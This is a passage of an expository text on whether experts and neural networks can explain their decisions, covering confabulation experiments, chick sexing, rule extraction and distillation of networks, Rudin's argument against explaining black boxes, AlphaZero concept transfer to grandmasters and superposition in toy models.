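In a 2018 interview with *Wired*, Hinton said it would be a disaster if regulators insisted on explanations of how AI systems work, because people can't explain most of what they do either. Someone hiring a new employee relies partly on gut feeling, he said, and asking them to explain the decision forces them to "make up a story". He thought neural networks had a similar problem. A trained network has perhaps a billion learned numbers, and he said that if simple rules could decide whether a picture shows a pedestrian, pedestrian recognition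 would have been solved long ago.

His remarks combine two claims that need different evidence. One is that the reasons people give for their decisions are not what caused them. The other is that nobody can put tacit knowledge, the kind a person can use but not state, into a few simple rules. A doctor who recognises a rash at a glance might justify the diagnosis with a textbook symptom that she did not look for. Her explanation would be false as an account of her thinking, but a student could still use the symptom to recognise the disease.

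### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

The best-known evidence for the first claim is a mock consumer survey reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Fifty-two passers-by inspected four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which pair was the best quality, and explained their choice. The pairs were identical. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, almost everyone said no.

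However, the effect of position can be compatible with the reasons people gave. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may habitually pass over the first things they see in favour of later ones. If so, a shopper may have come to feel that the last pair was sheerer and chosen it for that reason. Her explanation would be wrong about the stockings and omit the source of the feeling, but it would correctly report the last step before her choice. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also concede that the factors they studied may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, so participants could have been right to say that something else mattered more. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a reappraisal of the stocking case, argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection, or looking into one's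 own mind, is supposed to reveal.

An experiment with word pairs is harder to explain in this way. 81 students memorised pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Eight such cues raised the average frequency of the target answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never cited one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said that the words had probably affected them. But these reports did not match the actual influence. For some target words nobody reported an effect, and for another, 2.4 times as many students reported an effect as the cue was estimated to have influenced.

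People also cite causes that had no effect. In another experiment, students watched a short documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that when people are asked why they did or felt something, they answer by judging what would be a plausible cause. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has probably considered why people in general enjoy parties, rather than examined his own enjoyment. He may also have checked that nobody he strongly dislikes was there. Such an answer can be true, but anyone with the same general knowledge could have given it.

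This account implies that outsiders should be able to predict the reasons people give, and should be as accurate as those people about what influenced their judgements. Nisbett and Bellows tested both predictions. They gave women a long file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor, and varied five details about her from reader to reader. For example, some files said she had superb academic credentials, and some said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant in four ways and said how each of the five factors had influenced each judgement. Outsiders who had not seen the file estimated the same influences from one-line descriptions. The experimenters measured each factor's actual effect by comparing the judgements of readers whose files contained it with those of readers whose files did not.

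| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be to clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no such relation. The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everybody knows what ought to count, and the outsiders were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose a stricter standard, under which a report is evidence that people are aware of the cause only if it is more accurate than what an outsider could say from a general description. The rule that an old woman's husband is old fails a similar standard when it is offered as an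 explanation of Hinton's family-tree network.

The correlations in the table are imprecise because each compares only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.14 from five pairs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Critics have also objected to the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the same data found evidence that the readers did have some access to their own thinking. In the case of intelligence, the proposed standard couldn't have detected such access, because the outsiders' estimates were already almost perfect. Averages over many readers also don't show whether any particular reader was right about herself.

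### Reasons for a choice the person did not make

An experimenter can catch a false reason in an individual case only by knowing something about that person's choice that contradicts it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) did this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In some trials, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for the reasons for the choice. Three times per person, he used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face instead.

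Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including those they reported or picked out in interviews afterwards, they detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. They did no better when the two faces looked unlike each other. In most swapped trials, participants explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Of the participants who noticed none of the swaps, 84 per cent believed they would have noticed such a trick.

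Some of the explanations must have been confabulation, in which people sincerely give reasons that did not cause their choice. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman could not have chosen her for the dark hair of the woman in the photograph he was now holding. Other explanations still fitted the original choice, as when a participant holding a photograph of a solemn woman praised her smile. Many were too general to match to either face.

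Independent raters, who did not know which reports came from swapped trials, then compared these explanations with ones for choices that nobody had tampered with. They found no difference in how emotional, detailed or confident the two sets were. On what Johansson and colleagues call a radical reading, this result casts suspicion on the reasons people ordinarily give too. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a way to revive the research that Nisbett and Wilson had begun.

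The radical reading goes beyond the evidence, because true and false explanations can sound alike. A person who answers by describing the photograph in hand will mention the wrong face after a swap, but without a swap the same habit produces a description of the right one. What the experiment does establish is that a fluent and confident explanation is no guarantee that it reports the cause. (Language models also give fluent accounts of their own processing.)

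The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga found a more extreme case in patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In most people, speech depends mainly on the left half, which also controls the right hand and receives input from the right side of the visual field. Gazzaniga and his colleague Joseph LeDoux showed one patient a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that produced this answer had received visual information about the claw and the shovel, but not about the snow scene.

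Gazzaniga attributed such answers to an "interpreter" in the left half of the brain that makes sense of whatever the person has done. The experimenters knew what had probably prompted the choice, and they knew that the speaking half of the brain had not received it. But few people have had this operation, and their brains lack a connection that other people use all the time. The case shows that a brain can produce a reason without access to the cause, but not how often an intact brain does so.

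### Asking in a different way

All these experiments asked people to explain a choice after making it. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that this is a poor way to use verbal reports. In their theory, people can accurately report what they are currently attending to, and can often recall it soon afterwards. They cannot report what they never attended to, and if asked to explain, they may fill the gap with general knowledge. Ericsson and Simon therefore preferred to have people think aloud during a task, without asking them to justify anything.

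Someone multiplying 24 by 36 aloud might say, "six times four is twenty-four, carry the two". Those words record intermediate results that the person uses, but they don't explain how "twenty-four" came to mind. Nisbett and Wilson give a similar example: most people can state their mother's maiden name at once but can't say how they remembered it. They acknowledge that their studies could not show that people are never accurate, because nobody had interrupted the participants mid-thought or coached them in observing their thinking. The two sides disagreed about how useful verbal reports are, but both could accept that people are often aware of the successive results of their thinking and not of what produces each one.

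Ericsson and Simon's theory does not guarantee that a particular report is true. Researchers who compared reports given during a task with reports given afterward found substantial forgetting and fabrication in the later ones. A report still needs to be checked against other evidence.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, used the card trick as such a check. They repeated the choice-blindness experiment with 30 students, each due to receive three swapped photographs. After two of the swapped choices, the interviewer handed over the photograph and asked why the student had chosen it. After the third, the photograph stayed face down while the interviewer led the student back through the moment of choosing for 17 to 45 minutes. Here the interviewer asked questions like "What did you look at first?" and "What happened then?", never "why",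 and brought students back to what they had done whenever they started justifying their choice.

The students eventually detected 80 per cent of the swaps that followed a guided interview, against 33 per cent of the others. Their accounts in the guided interviews averaged 2,900 words, compared with 208 for the short answers. Some described steps that the short answers left out, such as imagining a conversation with the person in the photograph, or holding the first face in mind and laying it over the second.

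The result shows that the students still remembered the face, even though they did not report it when asked the usual question. But the difference is smaller for immediate detection. Students noticed the swap as soon as they turned over the photograph in 8 of 25 guided trials and 5 of 48 ordinary ones, and they reported the remaining detections when the experimenters questioned them at the end. The interviewer also knew which cards had been swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the recordings contain no hints about the faces, and that one person also switched the cards and asked the questions in the original experiment. No comparison group talked for half an hour about something else, or pictured the two faces again without describing the choice.

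Petitmengin and colleagues infer that the long accounts rested on reliable memories of the choice, since the same acts of recall allowed students to detect the swap. But a student who remembers the chosen face perfectly may not know why they chose it, and could be wrong about having compared the two faces like tracings. The researchers suggest that a better test would be to record eye movements and see whether students who say they started with the left-hand photograph really did.

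### A rule that experts had not written down

Hinton's second claim should be tested by whether another person can use the explanation, and even a perfectly accurate account of how somebody chose a face would not help anybody else to recognise anything. Chick sexing provides such a test. Egg producers need to separate male from female chicks within a day or so of hatching, and professional sexers do this by opening the chick's vent and looking at the tiny bump inside. They can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 per cent accuracy, and spend less than a second looking at each. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), these experts claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

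In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to state what expert chick sexers knew. Biederman had looked occasionally at a published set of 18 pictures of male and female chicks for almost two decades without seeing what distinguished them. He and Shiffrar then visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the male bump was convex and the female one was flat or concave. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of this difference. The expert had shown them where to look, and the researchers described the difference in general terms, although some sexers already called males "round" and females "pointy".

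They turned this into a one-page instruction that took about a minute to read. Novices had to find two large side lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between or just above the ends of these. They were to call the chick male if the swelling there was round like a ball and female if it was pointed or flat. Novices classified 60.5 per cent of the 18 pictures correctly before reading the page and 84 per cent afterwards. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. A second group took the test twice without instruction and did slightly worse the second time. Five professional sexers scored 72 per cent on the same pictures.

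The novices might still not have been able to do the professionals' job in a hatchery. The pictures were chosen to show rare and difficult types, and when the scores are adjusted for how common each type is, the professionals' expected score rises to 84 per cent and the instructed novices' to 90 per cent. Professionals also work with live birds, whose bump they can press to change its shape, and they reported peak accuracies above 99 per cent after several years. None of the five recalled seeing simple diagrams like those on the page during training. They learned by sorting live chicks while an expert checked their answers, and on average reached 95 per cent accuracy in about two and a half months.

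Still, the instruction conveyed a large part of what the experts used for these pictures. There is also some evidence that the shape it describes influenced the professionals' answers, though not that they silently recited a rule about it. Before the novices read the instruction, they and the professionals found different pictures difficult (the correlation was 0.21). Afterwards, the two groups tended to miss the same pictures (0.82). In one photograph, the angle made a concave female bump look convex, and all five professionals called the chick male. They would be expected to make that mistake if they relied on the bump's shape, but would have no particular reason to if they used an unrelated cue.

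The case weakens one part of Hinton's argument. He inferred from the lack of a solution that no simple rules for recognising pedestrians existed, but here Biederman had failed to notice a useful rule for years, and experts had trained each other without writing it down. However, the rule is short only for readers who can already see. It specifies where to look and what shape to look for, and readers use their own visual system to find the lobes and recognise a bulge in a blurry photograph. A programmer in 1987 would have had to specify those steps as well, and would have had much the same difficulty as with pedestrians. How much an explanation has to contain depends partly on the tacit knowledge of the person who will use it, which also matters when trying to teach people concepts taken from a neural network.

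### Two accounts of where explicit reasons come from

In his 1988 paper on connectionism, Smolensky distinguished an intuitive processor, which handles perception, fluent speech and most skilled behaviour, from a conscious rule interpreter, which follows instructions in language one step at a time. A beginner in physics who works through a textbook procedure relies heavily on the rule interpreter, while an experienced physicist who sees how to approach a problem uses the intuitive processor. Smolensky rejected the idea that intuition consists of the same sort of rules running unconsciously, but he thought both processors could run on a network, with stable patterns of activity serving as the sentences that the rule interpreter follows.

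Rules in language make up for their slowness in three ways. Many people can access them, different people can check whether a conclusion follows from them, and novices can begin to use them. This makes stated knowledge valuable even if it is a poor record of how experts think. The instruction about chicks has all three advantages. A novice can consciously follow its steps while the intuitive processor recognises the shapes that the words mention.

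The same division suggests how a made-up reason could arise. If the intuitive processor settles on the right-hand stockings, the rule interpreter may receive only the result, such as a feeling that this pair is best. It would then have to build an explanation from that feeling and general knowledge about stockings, so the explanation would resemble an outsider's guess. This would fit Nisbett and Wilson's findings, but Smolensky's account is better at explaining how people follow stated rules than how they form a new rule from a skill they already have. Two researchers produced the rule for the chicks by comparing pictures that an expert had marked.

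*The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), by Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, describes how a mind might make its own tacit knowledge explicit. It draws on Karmiloff-Smith's theory that children first learn a skill as a working procedure whose parts they cannot use separately. Later, the mind recodes this knowledge in a more abstract format that other mental processes can use, a step she called representational redescription. This can happen several times, and only the last format is available for speech. The original procedure remains, so a person may have the same knowledge in several forms at once.

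Karmiloff-Smith asked children to draw a house, and then a house that does not exist. Children of about four to six could usually draw an ordinary house fluently, but to make it strange they mostly changed the size or shape of its parts or left parts out. Children of about eight to ten also moved parts around and added things from other categories, such as wings. Both groups knew how to draw a house, but Karmiloff-Smith concluded that the older children had redescribed the procedure in a form they could take apart and recombine. Practice and a better grasp of what the experimenter wanted might explain some of the difference.

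Clark and Karmiloff-Smith argued that the usual networks of the time could not redescribe their own knowledge. Hinton's family-tree network, for example, encoded each person's generation but had no process that could pick out this code and use it for something else, such as sorting the people by age. Hinton had to identify the code from outside and supply the word "generation". If redescription is what makes knowledge explicit, then such an explanation is a new representation, which may be accurate or inaccurate about the old one, rather than a sentence that was in the network all along.

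An explicit account may also be less accurate about the world. In a study by Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder, children tried to balance blocks on a narrow bar, and some of the blocks had a hidden weight at one end. Children of four or five often succeeded by moving each block until it felt balanced. Many six- and seven-year-olds had formed a general idea that things balance in the middle, so they kept placing the weighted blocks at their midpoint. When the blocks fell off, they put them aside as impossible to balance. At eight or nine, children could balance them again because they took the weight into account.

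## Can a network's knowledge be rewritten as rules or taught to people?

Biederman and Shiffrar conveyed in one page much of what expert chick sexers used to judge pictures. If someone could write such a page for a trained neural network, people could use the network's knowledge without its weights or activations. Computer scientists have tried to do this since the late 1980s, and they call it rule extraction.

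*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) reviewed the early methods. The overview *Understanding the data* compares methods by the kind of rules they produce, the quality of those rules, and whether the method analyses a network's individual units. Quality includes accuracy (how often the rules are right) and fidelity (how well they match the network). Researchers usually measure fidelity by how often the rules and the network give the same answer, so rules can have perfect fidelity without reflecting how the network reaches its answers.

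### Rules from the weights

Several early methods treated each hidden unit as a switch and searched for the combinations of inputs that turn it on. Suppose a unit has three inputs, a, b and c, each with a weight of 2, and a bias of −3. Its total is positive when at least two inputs are on, so the method produces three rules: the unit is on if a and b are on, if a and c are on, or if b and c are on. The method then derives rules for the output units in the same way, using the hidden units as inputs, and combines the two sets.

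As Craven and Shavlik point out in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, this works only if the hidden units behave almost like switches. In Hinton's family-tree network, for example, the unit for generation had an intermediate value for the middle generation, so treating it as a switch would have merged that generation with one of the others. These methods also combined conditions only with "and", so a unit that needs any five of ten equally weighted inputs requires 252 rules. Craven and Shavlik had found in earlier work that the resulting rule sets were typically far too complex to understand.

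A distributed code makes the rules harder to understand. The rule "answer yes if hidden units 2 and 5 are on" is short, but it doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what those units stand for, and there may be no word for that. Replacing each unit with the rules for its inputs removes the unknown terms but produces many more rules.

Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* presents validity interval analysis, which gives each unit a range of permitted values instead of treating it as a switch, and uses the weights to work out which ranges are compatible. If a rule's conditions are incompatible with every answer except the one it predicts, the rule holds for every input that meets those conditions, including untested ones. This is stronger evidence for the rule than a high score on test cases. According to Craven and Shavlik, however, the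 method could verify rules but had no search that could find a concise set of them.

### Querying the network

Craven and Shavlik's own algorithm, TREPAN, never examines the weights. It builds a decision tree, a flowchart of tests that ends in an answer, using only the network's responses to inputs:

1. TREPAN runs the training examples through the network and labels each one with the network's answer, right or wrong.
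2. Starting from a single node, it repeatedly expands the node with the highest value of f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)). Here reach(n) is the estimated share of cases that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those cases on which the tree already agrees with the network.
3. To choose a test for that node, it considers at least 1,000 cases. If too few training examples get that far, it generates random ones that satisfy all the tests above the node, and obtains the network's answer to each.
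4. It finds the best single test, and then tries adding conditions to form a test such as "at least three of these five conditions hold".
5. It stops dividing a node when it is confident that the network gives nearly all cases there the same answer. In the experiments, it also stopped when the tree had 15 tests.

Ordinary tree-learning programs choose the tests low in the tree badly because few training examples reach them. TREPAN avoids this by generating as many cases as it needs. Craven and Shavlik compared it with C4.5, an ordinary tree-learning program, on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and classifying congressional voting records. The networks had at most 40 hidden units.

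| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Agreement of TREPAN tree with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though the difference on the promoter task was not statistically significant. They also had fewer tests. On the protein-coding DNA task, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 tests and C4.5's averaged 155.

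The promoter tree agreed with the correct answers more often than with the network. The tree was wrong in 12.4 per cent of cases and the network in 9.4 per cent, and they disagreed in 14.3 per cent. When there are only two possible answers, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so both were wrong in only about 3.75 per cent of cases. The tree therefore repeated only about 40 per cent of the network's mistakes, which makes it a poor guide to where this network goes wrong, though it is a fair guide to promoters. The same calculation for voting gives a repeat rate of about 83 per cent.

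The generated cases may also be unrealistic, because TREPAN draws each feature's value separately and can combine values that never occur together. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) warns that extracted trees are only as trustworthy as the procedure that validates them. *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, by TREPAN's developers, reports a tree that matched a network's accuracy in predicting the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. But two models can be equally accurate on such a noisy task and still make different mistakes.

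### A tree trained on a network's outputs

A decision tree used this way is a surrogate model, a more readable model that people study in place of the network it imitates. (Some researchers now build surrogates from a network's activations to trace its circuits.) In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) went further and proposed using the tree instead of the network. They thought it wise to stop trying to explain a network's decisions through its hidden units, because the effect of each unit depends on all the others in its layer. Their tree imitates the network's outputs but works in a completely different way.

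The tree takes the pixels of an image, x, as its input. At each node i it has a filter w_i, which contains one weight per pixel, and a bias b_i. The probability of taking the right-hand branch is

p_i(x) = σ(β(x·w_i + b_i))

where σ is the same curve as in the units of Hinton's family-tree network, and β sets how sharply the node decides. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching the leaf at its end. Each leaf holds a fixed list of probabilities for the ten digits, and the tree answers with the list at the most probable leaf. In a tree of depth 8, the explanation of a decision is therefore eight filters and the branch taken at each. Averaging over all 256 leaves was slightly more accurate, but an explanation would then have to include every filter in the tree.

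On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network classified 99.21 per cent of test images correctly. A tree trained only on the correct labels reached 94.45 per cent at best. Distillation, which trains the tree on a mixture of the correct labels and the network's output probabilities, raised this to 96.76 per cent. The probabilities contain information that the labels leave out, such as that a particular 3 looks rather like an 8. Distillation closed about half the gap, but the tree still made four times as many errors as the network. On a set of capital letters described by numerical measurements, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0 to 81.0 per cent. This closed only about a sixth of the gap to the group of networks used to train it, which scored 95.9 per cent.

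These trees are also harder to read than TREPAN's, since each test is a weighted sum over the whole input, like a unit in a network's first hidden layer. Frosst and Hinton displayed these weights, called filters, as pictures. One filter near the bottom of a tree separates 3s from 8s by checking two areas where extra ink would close a 3 into an 8. In a tree for Connect 4, the top filter separates games played at the edges of the board from those played in the centre. This is a useful observation about the game, whether or not the network makes the same division.

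### The gap in recent work

The gap now varies from large to none, depending on the task and the terms in which the readable model is written. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a network that chooses how to reconfigure a power grid. Their tree, with 100 leaves, matched the network's first choice in 78.3 per cent of test situations, and agreement within the top three choices was 99.9 per cent. A forest of 100 trees with over 190,000 nodes did worse, matching the first choice in only 63.3 per cent. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes branches from a distilled tree step by step, so that a reader can see which cuts change the decisions.

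Other researchers distil networks into formulas. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (2026) does this layer by layer for networks that predict properties of materials and molecules. The original networks generally have the lowest errors, and the most accurate distilled versions have the most complex formulas.

On some mathematical problems the gap disappears or reverses. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026) reports tests in which networks and decision trees classified equations by whether they have only real solutions. For quadratic equations, ax² + bx + c = 0, networks given a, b and c were right 99.3 per cent of the time. Decision trees given the single ratio b²/ac found a threshold near 4, as in the school formula, and were always right. For cubic equations, networks given the coefficients scored 98.5 per cent, and trees given a suitable ratio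 again scored 100. But somebody had to supply those ratios. Networks given the quadratic ratio also reached 100 per cent, so choosing the right terms closed the gap. Like the kinship definitions for Hinton's network, a tree that is always right does not reproduce the network's mistakes.

Sometimes the obstacle is the tree format. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) proves that repeating a certain simple tree a fixed number of times gives a function that is quick to compute but has no decision tree of manageable size. Deciding whether an odd number of 20 switches are on is a simpler example. The instruction "start with 'even' and change your answer at each switch that is on" fits on one line, but a tree that tests one switch at a time must test all 20 on every path, so it has over a million leaves. A tree may therefore be huge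 only because the format cannot express repetition.

Access to a network's internal states can also make it easier to find a decision tree that matches the network. Boix-Adsera's *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that uses these states as well as the network's answers to queries, which makes it faster than the best known ways of learning a tree from data or queries. The algorithm relies on the network representing partial paths through the tree as directions in its activations. A method for converting a network into rules may therefore have to start by reading its distributed representations.

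### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects using surrogates to explain models that make important decisions. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation completely faithful to what a model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and she concludes that people cannot trust either the explanation or the model.

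But two descriptions can give the same output for every input without having the same form. A table that lists every setting of the 20 switches has over a million rows, yet it computes the same function as the one-line instruction. *Editable XAI* (2026) describes how to convert a decision tree exactly into a neural network. Someone given only that network would have a black box, even though a perfect, readable explanation of it exists. Rudin counts such a model as interpretable in a parenthesis. Her claim then applies only to models with no readable equivalent, and we can't determine by logic alone which trained networks lack one.

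She also argues that even close agreement would not be enough. COMPAS, a proprietary tool, predicts whether people will be arrested again after release from jail or prison. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to its scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. In that case, the simpler model could predict the scores well by using race even though COMPAS does not.

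This can happen only because the models are compared on cases where race and criminal history tend to go together. If race were changed while the other inputs stayed fixed, the two models would give different answers. Agreement on every possible input would therefore show which inputs matter, but not which intermediate steps the model uses.

The objection about the remaining 10 per cent is weaker, because anyone who has both models can run them on the case at hand and discard the explanation if the answers differ. But this check doesn't catch cases in which the models agree for different reasons.

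Rudin advises using a readable model from the start. She says that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal that anyone who wants to use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives should first have to prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. This is a good rule for data such as ages and criminal records, where the inputs already have names, but it is much harder to apply to images, where someone has to find suitable terms first.

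### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

A network may also have knowledge for which people have no terms. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero and tried to pass it on to people without writing it down. AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible sequences of moves. It learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

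They defined a concept as a direction v in the activations of one layer. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero rated best with inferior lines, and looked for a direction along which the best line always scored higher:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ at every step t

Here z_t⁺ is the activation after t moves of the best line, and z_t⁻ is the activation at the same point in an inferior line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it sets most of them to zero. The best line must score higher by some margin, because otherwise v = 0 would satisfy the inequality. Reversing the inequality finds things that a plan avoids. To favour ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers started from positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move.

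They then filtered out concepts that could not be taught. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in less than 20 per cent of the positions exemplifying the concept. They trained this version on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

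Schut and colleagues removed 27.1 per cent of the rest with a test for novelty. They tried to rebuild each v from patterns in the network's activations, once using patterns from AlphaZero's games and once using patterns from human games. They kept v if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the better reconstruction. Passing this test is evidence that the idea is rare in human games, but players could know an idea that they seldom get to use.

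Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each studied three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each test. They first tried to find the best continuation unaided, then saw AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
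| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to solving 24 of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, these gains and losses can't produce a standard error below about 0.3, so the gain is less certain than the reported error suggests. Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept.

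### What the grandmasters learned

Nobody told the players what the concepts were, and Schut and colleagues had difficulty describing them. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moves it to g5, provokes a black pawn into attacking it from h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice near its own king.

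Schut and colleagues describe this concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, but they admit that what the two examples have in common may not be immediately clear. Their description fits much good chess and would probably not lead anyone to put the bishop on g5. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept solved two of four puzzles afterward, up from none of four before.

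The players may have learned the concept as tacit knowledge, much as chick sexers learned their trade. After seeing AlphaZero's line, one grandmaster explained that the queen move stopped a knight move and protected a pawn. Those reasons are sensible for that position, but he had not chosen the move himself, and his explanation isn't a rule that could be used to pick out the other puzzles.

They may instead have learned something more general, such as looking harder for moves that break the usual principles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to it because they already search for unusual ideas. Their results with the earlier versions of AlphaZero give some reason to take it seriously, because training on a concept's positions also improved play in random positions, and by more than training on random positions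 did. The human study had no comparison group that could separate the two explanations.

If the players did learn the concepts, AlphaZero's knowledge passed to them through examples without becoming explicit, and a grandmaster who wanted to pass it on would have to use examples too. The higher scores don't show that AlphaZero uses the direction v to choose its moves, since v might only help to select instructive positions. To test whether the players learned the particular concept, researchers could teach one group from its positions and another from equally difficult but unrelated AlphaZero positions, then test both groups on new positions of each kind.

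## Can readable features be extracted from the activations?

Schut and colleagues treated each of AlphaZero's chess concepts as a direction in the network's activations. Research on language models often extends this assumption to everything a network represents. (A language model is a network that has learned to predict how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words.) According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation h is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the amount of that feature in the current input:

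h ≈ f_1·w_1 + f_2·w_2 + … + f_d·w_d

Here w_i is the direction for feature i, and f_i is the amount of that feature, which is zero when the feature is absent. For a French text about bridges, the sum might include a "French" direction and a "bridge" direction, with thousands of other features at zero. If the hypothesis is right, an activation has separate parts even though each unit contributes to many of them, and researchers only have to find the directions.

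If there are more features than units, though, some of the features' directions overlap (superposition in the narrower sense), and rotating the axes is not enough to read the features.

### Three features on two units

*Toy Models of Superposition*, the 2022 paper that started much of this research, studied overlapping directions in very small networks. Each network receives a list x of feature values, squeezes it into fewer numbers and tries to restore it:

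x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, so Wx is the activation. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far the activation points along each direction, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ close to x.

In one experiment, a network had to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning each was zero most of the time, the network represented more of them.

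With three features and two units, the directions can point 120 degrees apart. Each direction then has an inner product of 1 with itself and −½ with each of the others. The network gives these results if b = 0:

| Input x | WᵀWx | Output x′ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, it produces false readings of −½ for the other two. ReLU sets these to zero, so the recovery is exact. When two features are active, each reduces the other's reading by half. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the output is zero.

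The two failures have different causes. For (1, 1, 0), a better readout would recover the amounts if we know that none is negative and that at most two features are active, because only (1, 1, 0) could then have produced the activation. For (1, 1, 1), the activation is the same as when no feature is present, and as Shi and colleagues point out, no readout can distinguish the two cases.

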